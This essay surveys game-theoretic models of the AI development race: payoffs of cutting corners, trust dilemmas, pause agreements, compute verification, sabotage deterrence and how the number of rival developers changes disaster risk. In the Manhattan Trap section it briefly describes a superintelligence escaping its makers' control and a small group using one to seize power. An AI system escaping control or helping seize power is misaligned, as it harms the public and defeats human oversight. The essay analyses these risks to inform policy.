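Developers also have less reason to cut corners if losing the race would not ruin them. Suppose two companies are level, and first place is worth 100 to either. If one is careful, it has a 5% chance of causing a disaster that leaves it with nothing, and a 50% chance of coming first if it avoids one. If it cuts corners, those chances rise to 15% and 80%.

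| Value of second place | Expected value of being careful | Expected value of cutting corners |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.5 | 68 |
| 80 | 85.5 | 81.6 |

The company does better by cutting corners when the winner takes everything, but by being careful when second place is worth 80. The switch happens when second place is worth about two-thirds of first. People who favor having many developers hope it will keep the gap between first and second place small, because customers can use several companies' products and no winner can shut out the rest.

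So far, first place in AI has not lasted. OpenAI led for years, but by September 2026 Anthropic was "currently winning that AI race", according to Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Even the American monopoly on nuclear weapons was brief. Alexander recalls that the United States used two bombs, mostly failed to press its advantage afterward, and let the Soviet Union steal the designs.

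But AI, unlike nuclear weapons, can help build better versions of itself. Amodei and Buterin both think this could make a temporary lead last. If they are right, first place will be worth nearly everything in the last stage of the race, and more companies near the front will mean more companies with a reason to hurry. The hope that first place will be worth less therefore fits today's commercial competition much better than the period when caution will matter most.

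Company heads also act on what they believe, so a leader who thinks the winner will take everything may cut corners even if that belief is wrong. The commercial prize is huge either way. Karpf reports that Anthropic was telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Adding developers can make falling behind worse, because investors may abandon the fifth-best of many companies sooner than the second-best of two.

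### Whether the field would stay large

Having many developers now does not guarantee that there will be many later. Buterin calls a balance among many AIs "an inherently unstable equilibrium". His doubts come from experience with Ethereum, whose community has tried to keep any one piece of software from running more than half of the network. The share run by Prysm, the most popular program, fell from above 70% to below 45%, but this took deliberate effort and would not have happened automatically through the market. Buterin thinks that if the most capable AI pulled ahead by improving itself, no outside force would be strong enough to restore the balance. Nielsen is also very skeptical, because information industries often end up with one dominant company.

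The cost of AI also favors concentration. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) points out that computers became smaller and more widely distributed after the 1970s, while AI systems are getting bigger and moving into ever larger data centers. If only a few organizations can afford them, those organizations may capture all the economic value, and concentration of power could be "the default path". Leaving the market alone may therefore not keep many developers in it.

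Buterin proposes "adversarial interoperability" as a remedy for monopoly, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes 'Adversarial Interoperability' Strategy to Combat Monopolies*. The term usually means making products that work with a dominant company's products without its permission, so that customers can leave more easily. This could help a small company that builds on AI models, but it would not give that company the money for a data center.

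Even a stable field of three or four companies would fall far short of what OpenAI's founders promised in 2015. Customers could use powerful AI but would not own it, and a company could change or withdraw a model they relied on. Releasing models for anyone to download goes further toward that promise, and Bostrom accepts that openness may make a small group less likely to monopolize the benefits of AI. He adds that free software helps only people who have the hardware and skill to use it. Similarly, Nielsen says he could in principle change his open-source web browser, but in practice he is stuck with what he is given.

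How much it helps to have several developers depends on the danger. Three rival companies with comparable systems could be a real obstacle to a coup by the head of one of them. They would do much less to spread wealth or give ordinary people a say in how AI develops.

### Who should set the pace

The question of who has a say became urgent in September 2026, when Amodei called on frontier companies to slow down. Goertzel (2026) recounts in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that Altman and Musk quickly supported the call, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported it more cautiously, and the White House pushed back. The small number of people who needed to agree encouraged those who favor a small field but alarmed those who fear concentrated power, since the heads of a few companies might settle a question that affects everyone.

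Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but does not want him to set the pace. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that AI companies in democratic countries commit to common rules, and that the United States coordinate with China. Karpf thinks these could all be good ideas, but says they would all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way.

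His main example is the evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator who sat at the next desk and did similar work for a fifth of the pay would eventually apply for a job there. Karpf expects the result to resemble the relationship between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop its client's fraud. He would prefer the Federal Trade Commission to enforce the law more aggressively and hold companies liable for harm.

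Amodei has since moved somewhat toward supporting legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that a second essay set out five things an AI law should include. A law would give the evaluators the government backing that Karpf says they need, but he also thinks it is a mistake to let the industry shape its own regulation.

Buterin objects to the strategy behind such plans as well as to the people in charge. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he describes a "Plan C" in which safety-minded companies gain a lead over developers they trust less and then push for a worldwide halt. He thinks such a closed race would deepen mistrust even among the safety-minded companies, since each would have to trust the others to give up their advantage later. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026)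 reports that, in a December reply to Alexander, he argued that safety should not depend on one company's decisive lead and called for open access to models, distributed defenses and international oversight.

Karpf wants regulators who can punish the existing frontier companies, and Buterin wants defenses and oversight that do not depend on any of them. Neither critic is mainly asking for more frontier companies, so someone could agree with both and still think that three or four are enough.

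## The case for slowing down by agreement among rivals

A developer that is only three months ahead can still take six months for safety work if the follower agrees to wait too. Supporters of an agreement think the follower has a good reason to accept, because an AI disaster would harm it as much as the leader. If they are right, rivals who fear the same disaster can slow down even when none of them has a lead.

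In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan simulates the choice between racing and pausing for a leading country and a follower six months behind. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race at full speed, 29% if only the leader pauses for 12 months, and 27% if both do. A 12-month joint pause is therefore hardly safer than a pause by the leader alone, but a joint pause can last longer, because a leader pausing alone would lose first place after 12 months. A 24-month joint pause lowers the risk to 7%.

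Gan's inputs are illustrative, and the 7% holds only if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's program. If the follower also finishes its program, the risk is 79% even with the 24-month pause. An agreement may therefore have to make the follower's AI safer as well as delay it.

### Prisoner's dilemmas and trust dilemmas

Whether an agreement can last depends on what each country would do if it were sure that the other would keep its word. In another of Gan's examples, survival is worth 1 to each country and sole control of advanced AI is worth another 4. The countries share control equally if they make the same choice. Racing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The chance of disaster is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both race. If both pause, for example, each can expect 0.9 × 3 − 0.2, or 2.5. A country's payoffs are:

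| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country races | 3.2 | 1.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0, although both would have preferred 2.5. A promise to pause does not solve the problem, because each country would gain by breaking it.

In a trust dilemma, a country does better by racing if its rival races, but better by pausing if its rival pauses. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the choice about superintelligence is of this kind, and illustrate it with these payoffs:

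| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 10 | 0 |
| Country races | 2 | 1 |

Here neither country wants to break an agreement that it expects the other to keep. They may still end up racing, but only because each fears that the other will. The countries need less trust in each other when they gain more from a joint pause. With these payoffs, a country should pause if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. If a joint pause were worth 3 instead of 10, that chance would have to be more than one in two.

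A higher risk of disaster from racing alone can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. If the chance of disaster when only one country races were 40% instead of 20% in Gan's example, racing alone would be worth 2.2, less than the 2.5 from a joint pause. Which dilemma the rivals face therefore depends partly on how dangerous it is to race alone. That may be less dangerous than a race between two, because a country with no competitor close behind has less reason to hurry.

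### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman's title refers to proposals for an American superintelligence project modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. The case for such a project assumes that the first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to protect their survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that a race would then be extremely dangerous in three ways.

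The first danger is war. A decisive advantage over a nuclear power would have to include a way around its nuclear weapons. A rival that saw this coming might attack American data centers before the system was ready. It would have no reason to attack if it did not understand what was at stake, but then it would not be racing either. The United States could try to hide the project, but its size would make that very hard. The rival might also hold back because it expected to win, but only in a race so close that nobody had time for safety. Better security against spies would not remove the problem, because a rival that could not steal the research would have more reason to attack.

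The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely it is, but they argue that the military assumption makes it worse and more likely. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would threaten its own makers if it escaped their control. It would also have to improve extremely fast to leave every rival behind, which would give researchers little time to develop ways to control it.

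The third danger is that a country racing to protect democracy from China could lose its own democracy, because the few people who controlled such a system could use it to seize power. They would also have built it quickly and in secret, without public debate.

Because of these dangers, both countries would be better off if neither raced, but that is also true in a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each country also prefers not to race if its rival has stopped. Even then, the risks of war and loss of control would give it reasons to hold back. The third danger is a less reliable deterrent, because a president who expected to hold the new power might welcome it.

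Katzke and Futerman describe a case in which a rational government would race. The government believes there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the government does not. It considers defeat by China as bad as human extinction. An agreement that reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to less than 10% would change this government's decision.

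Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also oppose racing but are less sure that it would lead to an attack. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war with another over research that looks harmless. The risk of an attack would be greater if one country's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also doubt that China is racing toward superintelligence, since they see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. In a trust dilemma, a false belief that China is racing can be self-fulfilling, because if the United States races in response, it gives China a reason to start.

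### When two states would choose to pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) worked out how bad a catastrophe must be before two states would both choose to pause. In their model, each state either races or pauses. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses puts safety first. It can still win, and its win carries no risk of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, and in the harshest version of the model a safe loss is worth 0. If there is a catastrophe, each state loses an amount C.

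Suppose the two states are level. In the main example, each has a 50% chance of winning if both pause. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 82%, but it creates a 12% chance of catastrophe. Racing is worthwhile only if C is below about 1.6.

A state whose rival is already racing has much less reason to pause. Pausing would lower its chance of winning from 50% to 18%, but would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to 12%, because the racing state would probably win. It would pause only if C were above about 8.9. When C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state wants to do whatever the other does, which makes the situation a trust dilemma.

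Now suppose that one state leads by 0.2 on the model's scale of capability, which gives it an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice. It could pause against a racing laggard and still win 62% of the time. But the laggard could raise its own chance from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader paused. The model's formulas then give these results:

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | States are level | One state leads by 0.2 |
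|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

Evenly matched states can keep a joint pause at a lower C than unequal ones, 1.6 instead of 3.6, because neither is a laggard, which would have more to gain by cheating. But near-parity also favors racing, which supports the people who want a clear leader. A race between evenly matched states can continue until C reaches 8.9, whereas with a gap of 0.2 the leader drops out once C passes about 1.4.

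Both states are more willing to pause if winning matters less. If the loser kept 30% of the prize, level states could keep a joint pause once C passed 0.8, and a race between them would end at 5.9. Greater uncertainty about how to build superintelligence has a similar effect, because hurrying then gives a state less advantage.

C measures how much worse catastrophe is than defeat. A government that considers the two equally bad, like the one Katzke and Futerman describe, has a C of 0 and will race when level with its rival. Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see catastrophe as more harmful. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several governments have set up since 2023. These suggest concern, but do not show that any government would risk defeat to avoid a catastrophe. Two members of Roussel's team work with the Future of Life Institute,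 which has called for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely.

### Racing when everyone shares the ruin

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches almost the opposite conclusion, that the size of a shared disaster does not restrain a race. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the first player to deploy it and nothing to the second. Deploying it costs 10, and there is a 60% chance that it is safe. If it is unsafe, each player loses 1,000. The first to deploy can then expect 60 − 400 − 10 = −350, and the second −400. Both results are terrible, but being first is better by 50.

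If each player lost 10,000 in the disaster, the results would be −3,950 and −4,000, and being first would still be better by 50. The loss cancels out because both players suffer it, whoever deploys. Tan calls situations in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it the "suicide region". This region grows as the disaster gets worse.

Fear of disaster can even make developers hurry. If each thinks its own safety methods are better than its rival's, each has a stronger reason to deploy first when the potential disaster is worse.

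The two models disagree mainly because Tan compares deploying first with coming second and leaves out the possibility that both players wait. If both waited in the example, each would get 0, which is much better than −350, and neither would want to deploy as long as it trusted the other to wait. Tan leaves this out because the model begins when the race is already under way and each player expects the other to deploy. Whether the winner takes everything does not explain the disagreement, since that assumption can hold in both models.

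The models also differ in whether a player can affect the danger. In Tan's basic model, AGI is equally likely to be safe whoever deploys it. In Roussel and colleagues' model, there is no catastrophe if a careful state wins, so a state can reduce the danger by being careful.

Roussel and colleagues' model better describes governments that can still choose whether to race, while Tan's better describes a country convinced that its rival is about to deploy. If each is right about its own case, an agreement is much easier to reach early. Tan expects verification to work well as long as inspectors can confirm that nobody is close to deploying AGI. Near the end of the race, verification could backfire, because a laggard that saw the leader about to succeed might deploy an unsafe system first.

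Tan's remedy is for the players to share the value of AGI. In the example, the second player would have to receive about 49% of that value to remove the first player's reason to deploy too early. An agreement might therefore have to both limit what the follower builds and promise it nearly half the benefits of AGI.

### Agreements with more than two parties

An agreement between the United States and China could cover most frontier companies, because each government can regulate those in its own territory. The treaty would need only two parties, even if dozens of companies were competing. But an agreement would be harder to keep if more states could build advanced AI.

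With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a country pauses if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will pause too. If it has several rivals and any one of them could ruin the pause, it must see more than a one-in-nine chance that all of them will pause. If the rivals decide independently, each of five must be at least 64% likely to pause, and each of ten at least 80% likely. Roussel and colleagues also expect more states to leave less room for a pause, although their model has only two.

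More rivals also require more inspections. If every country inspects every other, two countries need two sets of inspections and ten countries need ninety. A shared agency could reduce the ninety to ten, but every country would have to trust it.

Punishing a cheat also becomes harder with more countries. If one of two countries cheats, the other can restart its own program, but if one of ten cheats and another restarts, the pause may collapse for the eight that kept their word. Those eight have a reason to overlook a small violation, and a country that expects them to do so has more reason to commit one.

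With many capable states, no single government can veto dangerous development, though the countries that control the chip supply nearly can for now. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them. A small group of governments could therefore deny new chips to a country that refused to join. They will lose this power if other countries learn to make such chips.

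### What inspectors could and could not see

Inspections can deter cheating without catching every violation. In Gan's prisoner's dilemma, a country gets 2.5 if it keeps the agreement and 3.2 if it cheats successfully. If its rival finds out in time and restarts, the cheater gets only 1.0. A 32% chance of timely detection is therefore enough to make keeping the agreement the better choice. But at that detection rate, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, which is frightening if one success could bring lasting dominance.

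The time available to respond to cheating also shrinks during a pause, because computing power keeps growing. In Gan's scenario, a cheating follower would need 12 months to overtake the leader at the start of a pause, but only 5.7 months after two years. Inspectors would have to work faster, and after about 19 months the inspections would cost the countries more than they gained from the pause. If inspections cost half as much, the pause could last almost 32 months. By comparison, Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, calls for the United States and China to pause for five years.

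Close rivals need more monitoring. At the start of the pause, a follower with as much computing power as the leader but six months behind in capability could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it from trying would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

Most plans for verification focus on AI chips, which are easier to count than ideas. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could monitor known data centers with cameras, measure their power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the work operators had declared. If inspectors were still unsure what a data center was doing, they could have it shut down. They could also track new chips from the few factories that make them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes controls built into the hardware as feasible in principle, but some are much closer to ready than others.

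Hidden data centers are the hardest part. Analysts often measure computing power in H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. A site with the power of 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can usually spot. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling units as a hotel or supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-meter container. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 might escape detection if its owner tried to conceal it. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips are unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on public research, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

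*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a treaty that would forbid training runs of more than 10^24 calculations. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could reach that limit in about a month. Inspectors could not rely on satellites to enforce the limit and would have to depend on chip records and informants. As algorithms improve, a dangerous system will need fewer chips, so more groups will be able to cheat.

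Chip inspections would not reveal whether researchers had found a better way to train AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore examines how inspectors could check limits on research itself, and Scher and colleagues' draft would use interviews and whistleblowers. Such checks would intrude much more on people's work than a camera in a data center. Inspection is easier because few people can advance the frontier and they need computing power to test their ideas. But if AI systems take over the research, inspectors will have fewer people to interview.

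A country may also refuse inspections thorough enough to confirm that it is keeping the agreement, because they could reveal its military systems to a rival. Katzke and Futerman think this problem is manageable for superintelligence, because the project would be easy to tell apart from ordinary AI, and they suggest keeping its computers away from military ones. That separation is difficult when companies can use the same chips to serve customers and develop their next model.

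### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Countries might also restrain one another without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, which they compare to nuclear deterrence. They expect that if a country tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. The rivals might secretly damage the country's training runs, attack its computers openly or, as a last resort, bomb its data centers. If every country expected this, none would gain by trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are not advocating attacks.

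MAIM does not require countries to trust their rivals' promises, but its other conditions are demanding. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), countries would need clear limits that they could monitor, and the ability and will to attack anyone who crossed them. AI projects would also need security strong enough to keep terrorists and criminals from getting their systems, but weak enough for rival governments to observe and sabotage the projects.

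The main objection is that sabotage could lead to war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that the danger would grow if AI projects became better protected. If secret sabotage and cyberattacks no longer worked, a country could stop its rival only by threatening a missile attack. But Rendall and colleagues doubt that one nuclear power would attack another over AI, so a rival might not believe the threat. Restarting one's own program is a milder and more believable response to cheating. In Gan's example, a country whose rival is racing gets a payoff of 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it keeps waiting.

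MAIM becomes harder to manage with more countries. Any country capable of sabotage could try to stop a dangerous project, so each would have something like a veto, which a large treaty doesn't provide. But each could also misjudge a harmless project or blame the wrong country for an attack, and either mistake could start a war.

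## Whether more rivals make a race more dangerous

The 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues works for any number of teams, so it can show what happens when a third or a tenth developer joins the race. Models of two states, like the one Roussel and colleagues used to study a joint pause, cannot show this. In most versions of the 2013 model, extra teams make disaster more likely, but in one version five teams can be safer than two. Later models also give conflicting results about extra rivals, partly because they use different assumptions about who can cause a disaster.

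### The 2013 model in full

In the model, the team with the highest score (capability minus safety) wins, and the winner's safety level is the probability that its AI is safe. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the other teams. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

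Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score, so µ measures how much capability matters compared with recklessness. If full safety takes six months, a µ of 1 means that differences in capability can put one team up to six months ahead of another. With a µ of 6, the lead can reach three years, and a trailing team will often be unable to catch up by cutting corners.

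Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best given the others' choices, a situation game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. That choice depends on what the team knows, so Armstrong and colleagues work out the risk for teams that know no team's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

### Teams that do not know who is ahead

If nobody knows how capable anyone is, all n teams choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team then lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, however many teams there are. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's victory is worth s(1 − e), so the team gains se each time it wins instead of a rival. Its expected gain is therefore ε × se/µ.

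The team's own AI is also now more likely to fail. This matters only if the team wins, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en), which makes the risk of disaster 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

When µ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% risk, while five teams choose 0.2, which gives an 80% risk. Each of the five teams will probably lose, so it has less reason to worry about faults in an AI it may never launch. But a little extra speed improves its chances of winning by as much as it would with only one rival.

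Armstrong and colleagues thought the case where a team doesn't know its own capability was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be or which approach would work.

### Teams that know everyone's strength

If every team knows how capable the others are, only the gap Δ between the best two matters. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − Δ, so winning would be worth slightly less than s − Δ to the second team. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, and the leader can choose that level, or full safety if the gap is larger than e, without being overtaken.

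For example, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 when enmity is 1 and 0.6 when enmity is 0.5. A leader with a bigger lead or a friendlier rival can take more care.

More teams make the race more dangerous here because they shrink the average gap between the top two. When n capabilities fall at random between 0 and µ, that gap is µ/(n + 1). With µ and e both 1, it is a third for two teams and a sixth for five, so the risk rises from 67% to 83%. The risk is 75% with three teams, 91% with ten and 92% with eleven. In this model, a merger that left two teams instead of three would lower the risk by about eight percentage points, while one that left ten instead of eleven would lower it by less than one.

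These are averages, and the effect of a newcomer on a particular race depends heavily on how capable it is compared with the other teams. If the two best teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 when enmity is 1. Adding twenty teams with a capability of 0.3 would not change that level, but adding one team at 0.8 would reduce it to 0.1. A newcomer can also make the race safer if it is far ahead of everyone else. This agrees with the earlier argument that a leader considering a pause has to worry only about rivals close enough to overtake it.

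### Why five teams can be safer than two

A team that knows only its own capability, x, has to guess how strong its rivals are. It wins if all of them are weaker, which happens with probability (x/µ)^(n−1). As before, the team weighs a better chance of winning against a greater risk of failure, and the two balance when se(n − 1) = x(1 − s′), where s′ is how fast safety rises with capability. The solution is s = x/K, where K = e(n − 1) + 1, and any team with a capability above K takes full care. Strong teams take more care than weak ones because they are likely to win anyway and have more to lose from a faulty AI.

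The formulas for the three cases are:

| What teams know | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Their own capability | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)K) if µ < K; otherwise K^n/((n + 1)µ^n) |
| Everyone's capability | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ < e; otherwise 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)µ^n) |

They give these results for two and five teams:

| µ and enmity | Teams | Know nothing | Know their own capability | Know everyone's |
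|---|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| µ = 2, e = 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| µ = 6, e = 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 19% |

When µ is 6 and teams know only their own capability, a race among five teams is about four times safer than a race between two. Each team is less careful with more rivals, because the capability it needs before it takes full care, K, doubles from 1.5 to 3. But more teams also make it more likely that at least one is strong enough to be careful, and the strongest team always wins.

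With two teams, there is a danger only if both have capabilities below 1.5. When µ is 6, the chance of this is one in sixteen and the average risk is then a third, so the overall risk is 2.1%. With five teams, all five must be below 3. The chance of this is one in thirty-two and the average risk is then a sixth, so the overall risk is about 0.5%. When µ is only 2, no team can reach 3, so even the best of five teams cuts corners and the larger field is more dangerous.

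At an enmity of 0.5, five teams become safer than two once µ is above about 3.8. At an enmity of 1, the threshold is about 7.3. To reach even the lower figure, full safety would have to take less than about a quarter of the time that separates the best team from the worst, or about ten weeks if the serious competitors were spread over nine months. Six months of safety work in the same field would give a µ of 1.5, where extra rivals increase the risk. This exception therefore matters mostly to people who think safety will take little time, and they have less reason to fear a race anyway.

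The exception also holds only when teams don't know one another's capabilities. AI companies know some of what their rivals can do, because anyone can test the models they sell. But a company can keep stronger models to itself.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information is often dangerous, and that the race is never more dangerous when teams know nothing than when they have information. They also recommend encouraging teams to merge. Splitting up a team would help only in special circumstances, and the new teams would somehow have to forget how capable the others were.

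The model simplifies the race to a single round, so no team can react to a rival's carelessness or become more careful when it sees signs of danger. In it, all teams feel the same enmity toward one another, though a real company may mind losing to a foreign rival much more than to a domestic one. Only the winner can cause a disaster, the most capable careful team never loses through bad luck, and teams cannot make agreements. Adding or removing a team leaves the others' abilities unchanged, although a real merger would combine the merging teams' staff and computers.

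### Luck and closeness

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, so even a tiny advantage is worth having. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the outcome. Its model has only two states, so the results don't apply directly to races with more rivals, but they show when a close race is dangerous.

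In the model, a number, m, measures how decisive a small advantage is. If one state's score is 0.1 higher than the other's, its chance of winning is about 52% when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 95% when m is 30. The race is usually more dangerous when m is high, because cutting corners is then more likely to change the result. When m is low, progress depends mostly on luck, so a state gains very little by giving up safety.

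Luck also changes the effect of information. When states learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart relax, while those that are close cut corners. In one of Emery-Xu and colleagues' examples, with fairly hostile states, knowing the rival's capability makes the race more dangerous than knowing only one's own if m is above 6, and safer if m is below 6. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information is therefore weaker when breakthroughs are hard to predict.

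The Cold War provides examples of both reactions. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Americans might have held back if the Soviet Union had really been ahead and had proved it. By contrast, the launch of the satellite Sputnik, also in 1957, showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and the United States hurried to launch its own four months later.

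These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, since Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to fit its categories. The missile case also concerns how many weapons a country built rather than how carefully it developed a new technology. It does show that a state can race because it wrongly believes a rival is strong. An AI company could make the same mistake, and having more competitors would give it more chances to overestimate one.

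A wide gap between the leader and its rivals does not always make a race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when states use a technology before they have learned to make it safe. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary, a larger gap reduces the risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high. A hostile laggard may prefer a dangerous gamble to certain defeat. The case for a clear leader therefore depends partly on how desperate the followers would be.

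### Who can cause the disaster

In practice, a developer that comes second still has an AI system, which might also be dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model so that overall safety is a weighted average of both states' choices. Each state then takes less care than when only the winner's choice counts, because it bears only part of the effect of its own carelessness. If the two states count equally and enmity is 1, the safety level in the no-information case falls by half. In the example with µ equal to 1 and no luck, the risk rises from 50% to 75%. If ten developers shared responsibility in this way, each might bear even less of the effect of its own choices.

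Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes instead that any player can trigger a disaster that destroys everyone, and that the most reckless player sets the level of risk. This gives the opposite result for races with more rivals. One of Polborn's examples is the fear among Manhattan Project scientists that an atomic explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. If that had been possible, it would not have mattered which country tested a bomb first.

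Each player chooses how much freedom to give its technology. More freedom makes the technology stronger but causes a disaster past an unknown threshold. A player's payoff is -1 in a disaster, the value of the prize if it wins, and 0 if it survives but loses. A player that is more restrained than a rival can match that rival without adding to the danger, because the rival has already taken the greater risk. All players therefore end up giving their technology the same level of freedom, and the player that values the prize most determines how high that level can be.

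A single developer would act more safely than any group of competitors. Among groups, two competitors are the worst case, and each additional one makes the race safer, provided that no player values victory more than it fears disaster. In Polborn's example, a disaster is ten times as bad as winning is good, and a player with 10% fewer restrictions than its only rival wins about 95% of the time. By Polborn's formula, the risk of disaster is then 42% with two players, 32% with five and 21% with ten.

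The improvement is much smaller than this, because the formula checks only whether a player would gain from a tiny increase in recklessness. With more than two players, one can sometimes gain from a larger increase. Under Polborn's full definition of an equilibrium, the risk is about 38% with five players and 34% with ten, so risk still falls as players are added.

Polborn's result differs from the 2013 model's mostly because the two models treat the danger of carelessness differently. In the 2013 model, a team that is unlikely to win has little reason to worry about its own AI, and extra rivals make it even less likely to win. In Polborn's model, a careless player endangers itself even if it loses, and extra rivals don't reduce that danger. They do reduce the benefit of carelessness, because a small advantage is less likely to be enough against nine equal rivals than against one.

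Polborn's result depends on the newcomers being no more reckless than the players already in the race. Suppose a small advantage is less decisive, so that a player with 10% fewer restrictions than its only rival wins 57% of the time. With two players who each value the prize at 0.1, the risk is about 7%. If three more join and one of them values the prize at 0.3, the risk rises to about 12%. A larger field is more likely to include a player who values the prize that highly. Polborn also notes that there is always another equilibrium in which nobody takes any care, since one player's restraint is useless when another has none.

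Polborn's model also has a single threshold, so a level of freedom that is safe for one player is safe for all of them, and ten equally careful players create no more risk than one. Real AI systems may fail for different reasons. The model therefore fits better when developers use nearly identical methods and share the same unknown danger. When each new system has its own faults, extra developers add risk even if they are all somewhat more careful.

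### Dividing the same resources among more companies

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn build a model in which more competitors make the race riskier. Companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety, so a company that puts more into speed has less left for safety. In Polborn's earlier model, by contrast, restraint made the technology weaker but used up no money or computers.

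If more companies share the same total resources, each spends a larger fraction on speed, so the industry moves faster and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that "the more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes".

In the model, a company can also expect to benefit from reaching AGI until the number of companies passes a critical level, after which they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. According to Dziuda, they do so because a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it joined the race, so it might as well compete and hope to win. Tan's "suicide region" has a similar cause, but in this model the number of competitors helps determine whether companies reach that point.

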